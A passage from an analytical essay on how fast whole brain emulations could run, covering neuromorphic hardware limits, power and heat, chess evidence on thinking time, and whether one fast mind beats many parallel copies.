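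In the digital simulations described earlier, larger networks ran more slowly. On a BrainScaleS wafer, all the circuits work at once, so a network's running time does not depend on its size, as *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) points out. But the network has to fit on the hardware. A wafer has more than twice as many neurons as the cortical microcircuit that Schöfmann and colleagues ran at 22.7 times real time, but only about a seventh as many synapses.

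### From a wafer to a brain

Each H100 in the 20,000-chip machine would simulate 4.3 million neurons by using the same circuits for each in turn. Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) write in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* that analog circuits can't be shared this way, so every neuron and synapse needs its own circuit. At 44 million synapses per wafer, a human brain with 170 trillion synapses would need about 3.9 million wafers. Modern manufacturing could fit more synapses on each wafer, but Heinemann and Schemmel note that analog circuits gain less from it than digital ones.

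Wiring is another obstacle. Each neuron circuit on the wafer accepts 224 synapses, and engineers can join up to 64 circuits into one neuron with 14,336 synapses. An average human neuron has about 2,000 synapses and would need nine circuits, which cuts the wafer's capacity to about 22,000 neurons. Spikes travel along shared lines with a limited number of switches, so the software that lays out a network sometimes finds no free hardware synapse for a connection and drops it. Vogginger and Mayr attribute these losses to both the hardware and the software. Losing a few connections may not matter in a random network, but in an emulation those connections might store part of someone's memory.

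Analog components also vary from one copy to the next, and some fail. In *From Clean Room to Machine Room*, Schmidt, Montes and colleagues (2023) describe a design that tolerates both problems well enough to run a wafer-scale chain of neurons that fire in synchrony. They call it the largest network yet run on analog components with individual synapses. An emulation would also have to reproduce the particular strength of each synapse, but the wafer stores each strength in four bits, or 16 levels.

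A digital emulation can pause until a late spike arrives and then continue without error, but analog circuits can't pause, so a late spike changes what the network does. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds between chips. At S = 1,000, that is about a millisecond of brain time, which is roughly a tenth of a typical membrane time constant but ten times the shortest delays in realistic models. At S = 1,000,000, the same delay would be about a second of brain time.

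Heinemann and Schemmel have designed direct links between chips that take 16 nanoseconds per hop in simulation. Their address format can label 524,288 neurons, enough for 1,024 chips, and reusing labels would allow more. But a human brain would need about 1.3 billion BrainScaleS-2 chips. In a square grid of that size, a message between opposite corners would take about 72,000 hops and 1.2 milliseconds, which is more than a second of brain time at S = 1,000. Long-distance links would shorten the trip, but engineers would have to design that network too.

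Progress towards larger systems has been slow. By 2017 the Heidelberg installation had 20 wafer modules, and *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) described a planned second generation that could spread experiments across several hundred wafers. The system that Ilmberger and Schemmel described in 2025 holds up to 24 separate chips, and they took measurements on a four-chip prototype. They expect to be able to connect at least 120 chips, with a total of 61,000 neurons and 15 million synapses, fewer of each than one first-generation wafer has. They attribute the small size largely to reused parts and past design choices, not to basic limits of the architecture.

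### Energy and heat

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. By comparison, 20,000 H100s, which the earlier calculation suggests could run one emulation at about real time, draw 14 megawatts at 700 watts each. If a machine used the same energy for each operation at every speed, its power would rise in proportion to the speedup S.

| Speedup (S) | Starting from the brain's 20 watts | Starting from the GPU cluster |
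|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 watts | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 20 kilowatts | 14 gigawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 20 megawatts | 14 terawatts |

Fourteen gigawatts is the output of about 14 large nuclear reactors, and 14 terawatts is about four times the world's average electricity generation. The cluster figures exclude cooling. Latency would keep the cluster well below S = 1,000 however much power it had. The cluster uses 700,000 times as much energy as the brain for each subjective second, so hardware efficiency matters more than any other assumption in the table.

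BrainScaleS-2 is also far less efficient than the brain. The boards that connect 24 chips draw about 400 watts. Scaling that by the number of synapses gives about 22 gigawatts for a human brain at S = 1,000. Ilmberger and Schemmel say these boards use more than ten times as much power as the chips, so the chips alone would need less than about two gigawatts.

Heat limits how small a fast machine can be. A ball with the volume of a brain has a surface of about 0.055 square metres. At S = 1,000 and the brain's efficiency, that surface would have to shed 20 kilowatts, or about 360 kilowatts per square metre. An H100 chip gives off roughly twice as much per square metre, so engineers could probably manage it, although removing heat from the middle of a solid ball is harder than cooling a flat chip. At S = 1,000,000, the ball would have to shed about 500 times as much heat per square metre as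 an H100. Cannell starts from 10 watts and estimates that a millionfold speedup would take 10 megawatts and make the surface hotter than the Sun's.

Spreading the machine out solves the heat problem but lengthens the signal paths. At an H100's heat output per square metre, a 20-megawatt machine needs about 29 square metres of chips, or a flat sheet 5.3 metres on each side. By the signal-speed formula, a machine that wide could run at most 1.2 million times faster than fibres that carry signals at 3.5 metres per second, and 35,000 times faster than fibres that carry them at 120 metres per second. Shrinking the machine to shorten the paths, as Hanson suggests, makes the heat problem worse, because a machine a tenth as wide with the same power has 100 times as much heat passing through each square metre.

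Cannell argues that the brain is slow because slowness saves energy. On 10 watts, a machine can run a huge memory slowly or a tiny one fast, and a learning system needs the huge one. The proportional table may understate the power fast machines need, because faster switching generally requires a higher voltage and so more energy per operation.

People disagree about how far engineers could improve on the brain's 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, the Landauer limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell estimates that a reliable bit takes about one electronvolt and concludes that the brain is already close to the limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that a computer could in principle recover most of that energy, and that moving a bit requires no minimum energy. By its figures, the minimum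 energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that Cannell allows for an analog one. Cannell answered that the original claim concerned conventional computers, which turn the energy of each erased bit into heat, and that nobody knows whether computers that recover it will ever be practical. These positions can both be true, in which case the power figures that start from 20 watts describe hardware about as efficient as a brain, and physics permits more efficient hardware that nobody yet knows how to build.

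### The claimed ceilings compared

Only the BrainScaleS figures in this table come from working machines, and those machines hold a tiny fraction of a brain.

| Claimed speedup | Origin | Main assumption | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* | 20,000 GPUs always work at full speed | Calculation from chip specifications |
| 100–1,000 | Cannell's later estimate | Memory and computation are merged, and only the volume of traffic between regions matters | Rough calculation |
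| 1,000–10,000 | BrainScaleS | The network fits on the available analog circuits | Working hardware with up to about 200,000 neurons |
| 10,000 | Cautious clock-rate argument | 1,000 successive operations per spike are enough, messages included | Guess |
| 1 million | Hanson, from computing time | 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits are enough for one firing | Calculation from an illustrative number |
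| 1–2 million | Engineer's comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* | Every connection has its own multiplier, and distance doesn't matter | Calculation for a machine that nobody has built |
| 1 million–300 million | Hanson, from signal speed | The machine is the size of a brain, and signal delay is the only limit | Upper bound from physics |
| 10 million | Simple clock-rate comparison | One clock tick does the work of one spike | Ratio of two frequencies that measure different things |

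## Whether more thinking time produces better thinking

The benefit of a fast emulation's extra subjective time depends on how much a mind's answers improve as it thinks longer, and on whether anyone needs the answers by a certain date.

### With and without a deadline

Let Q(t) be the quality of the best answer a mind has found after subjective time t. If the answer is due after clock time T, a mind at speedup S has S·T of subjective time, so its answer has quality Q(S·T). Without a deadline, people can wait until the answer is good enough. If the mind needs subjective time U to reach that point, the answer arrives after clock time U/S and is no better than it would have been at ordinary speed. The fast mind can then start on another problem, so it can solve more problems in the same clock time.

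Suppose an engineer has eight hours to check a bridge design for faults, but would need 80 hours to find every fault they are capable of finding. An emulation of the engineer at S = 10 finds them all within the eight hours, so the bridge is safer. At S = 1,000, the emulation finds the same faults in about five minutes. The bridge is no safer than at S = 10, but the emulation could check 100 such designs in the eight hours.

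On some tasks, even the first increase in speed gets more done in the same time without improving the result. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where a person running ten times faster would find the same fact ten times sooner.

Death also limits how long a person can work on a problem. Someone with a 40-year career can't finish a problem that would take one mind 200 years. An emulation at S = 1,000 could finish it in 73 days if it stayed capable for 200 subjective years. An emulation that stayed capable for that long at S = 1 could also finish it, but it would take 200 years.

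Running an emulation faster gives it more time to think before a real-world deadline, but doesn't change how much its thinking improves with time. If the quality of its thinking levels off below what a problem requires, no speedup will let it solve the problem.

### Speed and quality

Bostrom calls a mind with a higher curve a quality superintelligence, meaning a system at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking. It could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. He explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

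The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had drawn a similar distinction earlier, in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs fast. Strong superhumanity would require more than extra speed, though Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This definition doesn't mention time, so it can't settle whether a fast emulation of an ordinary person would count. With an hour to write a report, an ordinary person emulated at S = 1,000 would have almost six weeks of subjective time and might well outdo the best human expert. If both could take as long as they liked, the expert might win.

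### The fast dog

Vinge asked whether a dog with a mind fast enough to live through a thousand years would ever have a human-like insight, and implied that it would not. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes a firmer version of this argument by Toby Walsh, who argued in 2016 that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

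1. A faster mind with the same inputs has the same thoughts as a slower one, only sooner.
2. A sped-up mind can therefore achieve only what the same mind would achieve at ordinary speed with more time.
3. Some minds can't achieve some results in any amount of time, as a dog can't learn chess.
4. Some results are as far beyond an ordinary human mind as chess is beyond a dog's.
5. Speed alone will therefore never let an ordinary human mind achieve those results.

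The first two premises follow from the uniform speedup argument, and few people would dispute the third, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth. The dog can't read the rules of chess, ask about them or write down a position, whereas people can do the equivalent for most problems. The analogy holds only if human minds also lack something that more time would not supply.

In 1997 Bostrom asked the Extropians mailing list, an online forum about future technology, whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would. The programmer Hal Finney had argued in an earlier debate that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. In his reply to Bostrom, *Re: Genius dogs*, Finney (1997) recalled suggesting an experiment in which an average person would get unlimited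 time to solve hard problems from the tests of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs.

Such an experiment would separate speed from ability better than an ordinary aptitude test. People lose marks on a timed test because they run out of time or because some questions are too hard for them, and extra time can help only with the first problem. The questions a person still failed with unlimited time would show where their curve levels off. However, even a clear result would apply only to puzzles that take minutes or hours, whereas Einstein worked on general relativity for years.

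Bostrom answered premise 4 by arguing that a person of normal intelligence, with enough scrap paper, time and patience, can act as a universal Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computation if it has the right program. An average person could therefore work through a genius's program by hand, and Bostrom thought that even dogs could be made to perform at a genius level in a similar way.

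Finney objected that this assumes someone has already written the program, which is the hard part. Also, the intelligence would belong to the program, not to the person or dogs carrying it out. This second point is a familiar reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

Finney's objection shows that being able to carry out every step of a solution is different from being able to find one. Physics students of fairly ordinary talent now learn general relativity in a few years. They can follow each step, but Finney claimed that they would never have discovered the theory themselves. Nobody has tested whether they could if they had centuries to think.

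### A society that speeds up

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter applies the uniform speedup argument to a whole society. He imagines uploaded minds living in a virtual world on a computer that gets faster and faster. The minds can notice the speedup only if they can observe the real world, where people then seem slower but no less intelligent. To outside observers, the virtual society soon becomes too fast to follow. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion isn't necessarily an intelligence explosion.

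The table shows how, in Hutter's account, the mind's decisions change when only the mind speeds up and when only its surroundings do.

| What speeds up | New information per subjective hour | Thinking per piece of information | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind and surroundings together | Same | Same | Same, but sooner |
| Only the mind | Less | More | Better reasoned, but based on less information for the time spent |
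| Only the surroundings | More | Less | Better informed, but less carefully reasoned |

If only the mind is sped up, it can think longer between outside events, and Hutter expects this to improve its decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. A detective with three clues might gain a lot from an extra day of thought, but after a century, more time might not help at all.

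Hutter finds a similar pattern in computer programs. Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which give better results the longer they run. On simple, well-defined problems such as search and planning, some eventually find the best possible answer. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, they tend to stop improving before they find it.

Some problems also have a best possible answer that no mind can beat. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe is easy to learn, and after that neither speed nor intelligence helps. Chess has perfect play too, but searching every possible game to find it is infeasible. Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the mathematical version of this definition has a maximum score. If humans were already close to the maximum, more advanced minds would differ from us mainly in speed and knowledge, and we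 could follow their thinking by playing a recording of it in slow motion. Hutter doubts we are that close but can't rule it out.

Hutter also points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. This shows that minds can differ in quality without differing in speed, which everyone in the debate accepts. It doesn't show that a human mind with more time would soon reach its limit.

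### The case for long thought

People who expect more from speed can accept that a fast mind has the same thoughts as a slow one. They argue that an ordinary human mind could achieve far more than any person has had time for:

1. Many large achievements consist of steps that an ordinary person could take one by one.
2. Notes and computer files can hold what a person's memory can't.
3. Study and practice improve the thinker, so steps that were once too hard become possible.
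4. A mind with enough time could design a better mind to take the steps that it still can't take itself.

Vinge's example supports the first step. Suppose you are locked in your home with only a narrow data connection to your captors, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that you would find a way to escape over some years of your time. Each part of the plan could be within an ordinary prisoner's ability. Trying hundreds of ideas might take you 25 subjective years, which would give your captors 13 minutes to notice.

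The third step is the main difference from the dog. Q(t) describes one attempt by a mind in its starting state, but a person who studies mathematics for ten years will have a higher curve on returning to the problem. An emulation would get this benefit only if it had plasticity.

Bostrom makes the fourth step by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. A speed superintelligence and a quality superintelligence are good at different tasks, so their direct reach differs. But each could eventually build the other, so their indirect reach is the same. This is compatible with the fast-dog argument, because the new insight would come from a mind that the sped-up mind built, not from the sped-up mind itself. Bostrom's argument still depends on an ordinary mind being able to find such a design, which is the kind of discovery Finney doubted an average person could make.

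Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which Hutter quotes, requires minds that think faster than human chip designers, but not better. Suppose computers double in speed every two years of their designers' work. Once minds running on those computers do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. These times add up to four years, when the speed would become infinite. Hutter notes that physics would probably stop the process before then. The argument also requires building and testing chips to speed up as much as designing them.

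The philosopher David Chalmers, whose 2010 analysis Hutter discusses, considers a case in which speed and intelligence explode together. Without relying on a definition of intelligence, he argues that if certain mental abilities tend to go with intelligence, and if minds with more of them can create minds with more still, those abilities may grow explosively. For an emulation, the difficulty is turning extra time into the first improvement in ability.

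*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, argues that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, even before any improvement in how well they think. It also argues that a strong advantage on one or two dimensions may be decisive, and gives the example of the Spanish conquistadors. Their brains were no different from those of the people they conquered, so small advantages in technology and planning can matter greatly between equally intelligent groups. But acting first counts in a conquest, so the example is better evidence that speed helps under a deadline than that longer thinking produces deeper insights.

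### Chess at different time limits

Chess provides the best data on how human decisions improve with more thinking time. Players compete under strict time limits, and researchers can grade each move using computer programs that play far better than any human.

Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points. If one player is rated d points higher than another, the stronger player's expected score is

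1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76%. A good club player has a rating of about 1,600, a master about 2,200 and a world champion about 2,800.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, estimates ratings directly from the quality of a player's moves. The method compares each move with a strong program's evaluations and uses a large collection of past games to find which rating usually goes with play of that quality. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, gives these results, with an error of about 25 points either way:

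| Format | Minutes per player for 60 moves | Quality compared with standard chess | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 5 | 575 points lower | – |
| Rapid | 25 | 240 points lower | 144 points |
| Standard | 150 | – | 93 points |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Going from 5 to 25 minutes is 2.3 doublings, and going from 25 to 150 is 2.6. Extra time helps throughout this range, but each doubling helps less at the longer time limits. By the Elo formula, a player limited to rapid time would score about 20% against an equally skilled player with standard time, and a player limited to blitz time about 4%.

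These figures are approximate. In *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), Regan preliminarily estimated losses of 200 to 210 points in slightly slower rapid chess and 280 to 290 points at the World Rapid Championships, which use the same time limit as the rapid games in the table.

Individual players can also differ from the average. Magnus Carlsen won the 2018 world championship in rapid tiebreak games with about a quarter of the standard time. Regan rated Carlsen's play in those games at 2,945, higher than in the 12 slower games of the same match. But the margin of error was 190 points either way, and Regan accepted that an opponent who puts up little resistance can make the winner's moves look better than they are.

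The effect of time looks smaller by a different measure. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' rapid games from six tournaments in Monaco with standard games between the same players. They counted a move as a blunder if a chess program rated it at least one and a half pawns worse than the best move. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 with less than 30 seconds. Chabris and Hearst considered the difference substantial, but the psychologist Fernand Gobet replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that a 36.5% rise in blunders is not obviously large when players have less than a sixth of the time.

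The two measures are compatible. As Gobet points out, top players probably lose more games through many small errors than through blunders, and a blunder count misses the small errors. Regan's ratings include them, and fall by 240 points with a similar cut in time. So how much extra time improves people's work depends partly on which mistakes matter for the job.

### Search and recognition

Chess players choose moves partly by searching through possible continuations and partly by recognizing patterns from earlier games. Search explains why each doubling of thinking time might improve play by a roughly constant amount. A player who considers b moves at each turn and looks d turns ahead must examine about b^d positions. Doubling the time doubles the number of positions the player can examine, which increases d by only log 2/log b. With three plausible moves at each turn, a doubling adds 0.63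 turns, and a thousandfold increase adds about 6.3 turns, or roughly three moves by each side.

Recognizing patterns depends less on thinking time during the game than looking ahead does. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, a 1996 paper by Gobet and Herbert Simon, examined games in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once and so had much less time for each move. He played only slightly below his usual level. In a later computer model by Gobet that stored 150,000 patterns, roughly as many as a grandmaster knows, patterns suggested 85% of the moves it considered.

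The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who compared chess players of different strengths in the 1940s, remarked that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes. The amateur had 180 times as long, or about seven and a half doublings. At 93 rating points per doubling, that would be worth about 700 points, enough to close much or all of the gap between the two players. If de Groot was right, the extra time was worth less than that to the amateur, at least for understanding a single position.

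This supports the view that speed can't replace quality during a game. But the quality of Euwe's play came from years of study and practice. The amateur might have done better to spend the extra time training than analyzing the position.

### Why long thinks go with bad moves

Some recent studies appear to show that more thinking makes decisions worse. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) used the chess program Stockfish to judge more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 tournament games between players rated at least 2,500. It excluded each player's first 15 moves, which players often know by heart. Players' faster moves were better on average, even after accounting for the position's complexity, how close the best two moves were and the time left.

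The finding held up in a larger study, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* by Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, published in PNAS in 2026. The sample was 215,000 moves from 3,600 games, according to osna.fm's *New Study Finds Speed Boosts Quality in Complex Problem-Solving*.

But the players in these studies chose how long to think. According to *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from LMU, the Munich university where Sunde works, the researchers believe that thinking time reflects how hard the position feels to the player. Players make obvious good moves at once, but when they think for a long time because a position confuses them, they often choose a bad move. A program's measure of complexity can't fully capture how hard a position is for a particular person.

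This effect can be large. In Regan's data, players rated between 2,000 and 2,200 at a 2024 senior championship had an overall quality of about 2,175.

| Moves included | Quality of play |
|---|---|
| Player chose to spend at most 10 seconds | 3,235 |
| Player chose to spend at most 30 seconds | 2,860 |
| Player chose to spend 5–10 minutes | 1,460 |
| Player chose to spend 10–15 minutes | 1,235 |
| Player had at most 3 minutes left on the clock | 1,540 |

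The players' quick moves looked stronger than the world champion's because they moved quickly when the right move was easy to see. When they had to hurry because they were almost out of time, they played much worse than usual. Sunde and colleagues likewise found that players with less time remaining made worse moves, after accounting for how long each player thought about the move.

A deadline can also change the kind of decision people make. *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess* (Carow and Witzig, 2024) studied World Cup games from 2013 to 2023, where differences in available time were largely outside the players' control. Players under time pressure chose less risky moves. An emulation with more time before a deadline might therefore take more risks, whether or not its judgement improved.

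### Experiments that change mental speed

People with faster reactions tend to score higher on intelligence tests. If speed caused the higher scores, making someone's brain faster would make them more intelligent. *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) tested this with nicotine, which speeds up some mental processes.

Schubert and colleagues gave 47 participants nicotine through the skin in one session and a placebo in another, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. In one task, participants memorized a short list and then decided as quickly as possible whether an item had been on it. Nicotine shortened their reaction times and the delay before the P3, a peak in the brain's electrical activity that typically appears about 0.3 seconds after something the person is looking out for. Intelligence test scores did not change significantly.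 The researchers concluded that some feature of the brain's structure may make people both faster and more intelligent.

The result is weaker than the title suggests. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues about the same experiment, gives a p-value of 0.078 for the test scores. If nicotine had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 8% of the time. The estimated effect on test scores was not much smaller than the effect on reaction times (0.05 compared with 0.08 on the same scale). With 47 participants, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect on intelligence.

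Other experiments with nicotine have had conflicting results. *Smoking and Raven IQ* reports that people scored higher on a difficult visual reasoning test in a session with smoking than in one without. But people know whether they are smoking, so their expectations might have affected the result. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes a Copenhagen experiment in which 24 non-smokers answered faster but less well after taking nicotine.

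None of these experiments reproduces what would happen to a fast emulation. Nicotine speeds up only some processes, and only slightly, whereas running an emulation faster would speed up all of them equally. An emulation at S = 1,000 would have 1,000 times as long for each question on a timed intelligence test as it would at S = 1, but it would do no better on an untimed one.

### Ten doublings

Suppose that every doubling of thinking time improves an answer by the same amount, k. With a fixed deadline, a speedup of S then raises quality by

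k × log₂ S

A thousandfold speedup is about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so it improves the answer by about 10k, where k is the gain from each doubling. A millionfold speedup improves it by about 20k, so going from S = 1,000 to S = 1,000,000 adds only as much as going from S = 1 to S = 1,000.

Regan's figures for rapid and standard chess give k = 93 points. But the gain per doubling was larger at shorter time limits, so it may keep shrinking. A curve that passes through all three of Regan's results, and in which each doubling adds about a sixth less than the one before, gives a total gain of

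404 × (1 − S^(−0.26))

points. It can never exceed 404. The table compares the two assumptions for an emulated chess player whose opponents keep to ordinary speed.

| Speedup (S) | Subjective time per game | Gain if every doubling adds 93 points | Gain if each doubling adds a sixth less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 hours | 308 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 104 days | 925 | 337 |
| 1,000,000 | 285 years | 1,850 | 393 |

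At S = 1,000, a strong club player rated 2,000 would play at 2,925 under the first assumption, above Carlsen's rating of 2,856 in December 2021. Under the second, the player would reach about 2,340, the level of a good master. At S = 1,000,000, the club player would reach 3,850 under the first assumption, above the 3,544 that Sunde and colleagues give for Stockfish. That much improvement may not be possible in chess, because nobody can play better than perfectly.

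The second curve fits the known results better, but that doesn't make it a reliable forecast. It predicts that cutting standard time by 25–30% would lower performance by 31 to 39 points, which agrees with the chess master Greg Shahade's estimate of 30-odd points. But if Regan's blitz and rapid figures are each wrong by 25 points, in opposite directions, the maximum gain could be from about 200 to about 1,260 points.

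### From hours to centuries

Regan's results cover 5 to 150 minutes per game, or about five doublings. Reaching 285 subjective years would take another 20 doublings. Even if chess players kept gaining 93 points per doubling for several days of thought, that would be little evidence of how much they would gain from a second century of thinking.

Extra time may also bring a different kind of improvement over longer periods. Within a game, it mostly allows more search by a player with fixed skills, but over years the skills improve too. A bright beginner rated about 1,000 who becomes a master at 2,200 gains 1,200 points, more than a thousandfold increase in thinking time within a game would add under either assumption. A mind that spent its extra time learning might therefore do far better than the table suggests.

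Thinking longer about each move may not be the best way to learn, either. During the pandemic, young chess players studied and played mostly online, usually at fast time limits. Regan found that they improved as much as they would have in slow tournaments played in person. Frequent games with quick feedback seem to have been enough. An emulation could get this sort of practice at its own speed by playing against a program, but in a field such as medicine, much of the feedback would come from patients and experiments, at ordinary speed.

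There may also be a limit to how long one mind can keep improving. Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity stayed the same would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. Notes can supplement a memory of fixed size, but the mind still has to find them, read them and understand how they fit together. At S = 1,000, an emulation would experience 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, while the longest human careers last only several decades.

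## One fast mind compared with many copies at ordinary speed

Hardware that can run one emulation at S = 1,000 could instead run up to 1,000 copies of it at S = 1, if it has enough memory for them all. Either way, it provides 1,000 subjective years of thinking per calendar year.

On real machines, the copies would probably get more thinking done. By the earlier estimates, two million H100s could run one emulation at 50 to 71 times real time, with latency taking up much of each step. The same chips in 100 groups of 20,000 could run 100 copies at one to 2.3 times real time, for two to three times as much total thinking. The single fast mind is then the better choice only if an hour of its thinking is worth two to three times as much as an hour of a copy's. That depends first on the order in which the work has to be done, which is easiest to see by assuming that both options produce the same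 total amount of thinking.

### Total work and the longest chain

Suppose a project takes W subjective years of work in total, and the longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes D of those years. P copies at ordinary speed need at least W/P years to finish the work and at least D years to get through the chain. One emulation running at S times ordinary speed needs W/S years. If S equals P, the fast mind is never slower than the copies, because it can do their jobs one after another in the same clock time. The copies can be slower than the fast mind, because they can't work on successive steps of a chain at the same time.

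If 1,000 unrelated insurance claims each need a day of work, a thousand copies can finish them in a day. One emulation at S = 1,000 can also finish them in a day, spending 86 seconds of clock time on each. If a proof has 1,000 steps, each of which needs a day of work and uses the result of the step before, the fast emulation still finishes in a day, but the copies take 2.7 years because only one of them can work at a time.

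Even a short chain of steps that must be done in order delays the copies. If the chain makes up 0.1% of the work and the rest divides perfectly, then by Amdahl's law 1,000 copies take about twice as long as one mind running 1,000 times faster. In a project with 100 years of work, that chain is about five weeks long.

This reasoning assumes that the fast mind has every skill the project needs and can remember everything it has done. The case for copies depends largely on this assumption being false.

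### Inherently sequential problems

Some jobs seem to require steps done one after another only because nobody has found a better method. One worker needs about a million steps to add up a million numbers, but enough helpers working at once can do it in 20 rounds, adding pairs of numbers in the first round, pairs of the results in the second, and so on. Other problems don't seem to allow any such shortcut.

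*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, a group of people could fill in many of the blanks at once. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so extra people don't help.

Their formal definition uses circuits made of layers of simple logic gates, where each layer can be computed only after the one before. A problem is parallel if such circuits can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, N, and a number of layers that grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. Otherwise, the problem is inherently serial.

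The best-known candidate is the circuit value problem, which is to find the final output of a circuit of logic gates, given its inputs. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, because a gate's output can depend on the outputs of earlier gates. An ordinary computer can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of N. The problem is also P-complete, meaning that every other polynomial-time problem can be efficiently translated into it. A fast parallel method for this problem would therefore give one for all of them.

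Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this is a conjecture, and Liu and colleagues list it among their assumptions. They propose that several broad kinds of problem are inherently serial, including mathematical questions, sequences of decisions and the motion of many interacting particles. They also give the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that changes according to eight rules. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so if the conjecture is true, there is no general shortcut for predicting a cell's state many steps later.

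Even then, we could conclude little from the conjecture about any particular project. It concerns how the hardest cases of a problem grow with size, and most cases in practice may be easier to divide. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and a team might find one in parallel. Some problems seem to need an exponential amount of searching, and for these Liu and colleagues expect total computation to matter more than its order. Copies could search different branches at the same time.

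Language models allow a rough test of this comparison, because a researcher can have one model reason at length or make many short attempts and take the most common answer. Liu and colleagues cite results on four mathematics benchmarks where longer reasoning consistently beat this kind of voting when both used the same total amount of text. On a test of PhD-level science questions, adding more votes stopped improving the results, while longer reasoning continued to help. But the attempts in a vote are made separately, so these results are evidence against using copies as voters and don't show how well copies would do if they divided the work and talked to each other.

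### Dividing one design among many people

A single mind doesn't have to explain its work to colleagues. It knows why it made each decision and, when it changes one part of a design, which other parts the change affects. Hanson therefore thinks it would be especially tempting to have a single very fast emulation write all of a large, intricate program.

Software engineers have worried about the time lost to explaining since Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Experienced members have to stop and teach newcomers, and a bigger team has more people to keep informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for 1,000.

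In 1913, Maximilien Ringelmann described the tendency of individual output to fall as a group grows. Brooks's law is a special case of this Ringelmann effect. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) reports a strong Ringelmann effect in 58 large open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that open-source projects instead produce more per person as they grow. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another study that found this, limited to projects with fewer than 20 contributors.

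Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, set out to explain the disagreement. Most projects on the code-sharing site GitHub are tiny, so a random sample contains hardly any large teams. The researchers therefore divided projects into ten size ranges, from two to 1,711 members, and sampled each separately, for a total of 201 projects. They measured output per member in eight ways, such as the number of lines changed.

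Gote and colleagues found that doubling a team's size was associated with a 22% to 30% fall in average output per member, after accounting for how much developers worked on one another's code. Developers also produced less when a larger share of their edits was to other people's code, as one would expect if understanding a colleague's design takes time. The software used to extract the data can also affect such results. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three earlier studies of software projects with four extraction tools. The main conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but the conclusion of the third depended on which tool was used.

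If output per member falls by 22% to 30% when a team doubles, total output rises by only 40% to 56%. After ten doublings, about 1,000 people would produce 29 to 84 times as much as one. These figures probably understate what 1,000 full-time copies could do. A core group may write up to 90% of an open-source project's code, according to *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*. Large projects also attract many people who contribute once and never return, which lowers average output per member without slowing anyone down.

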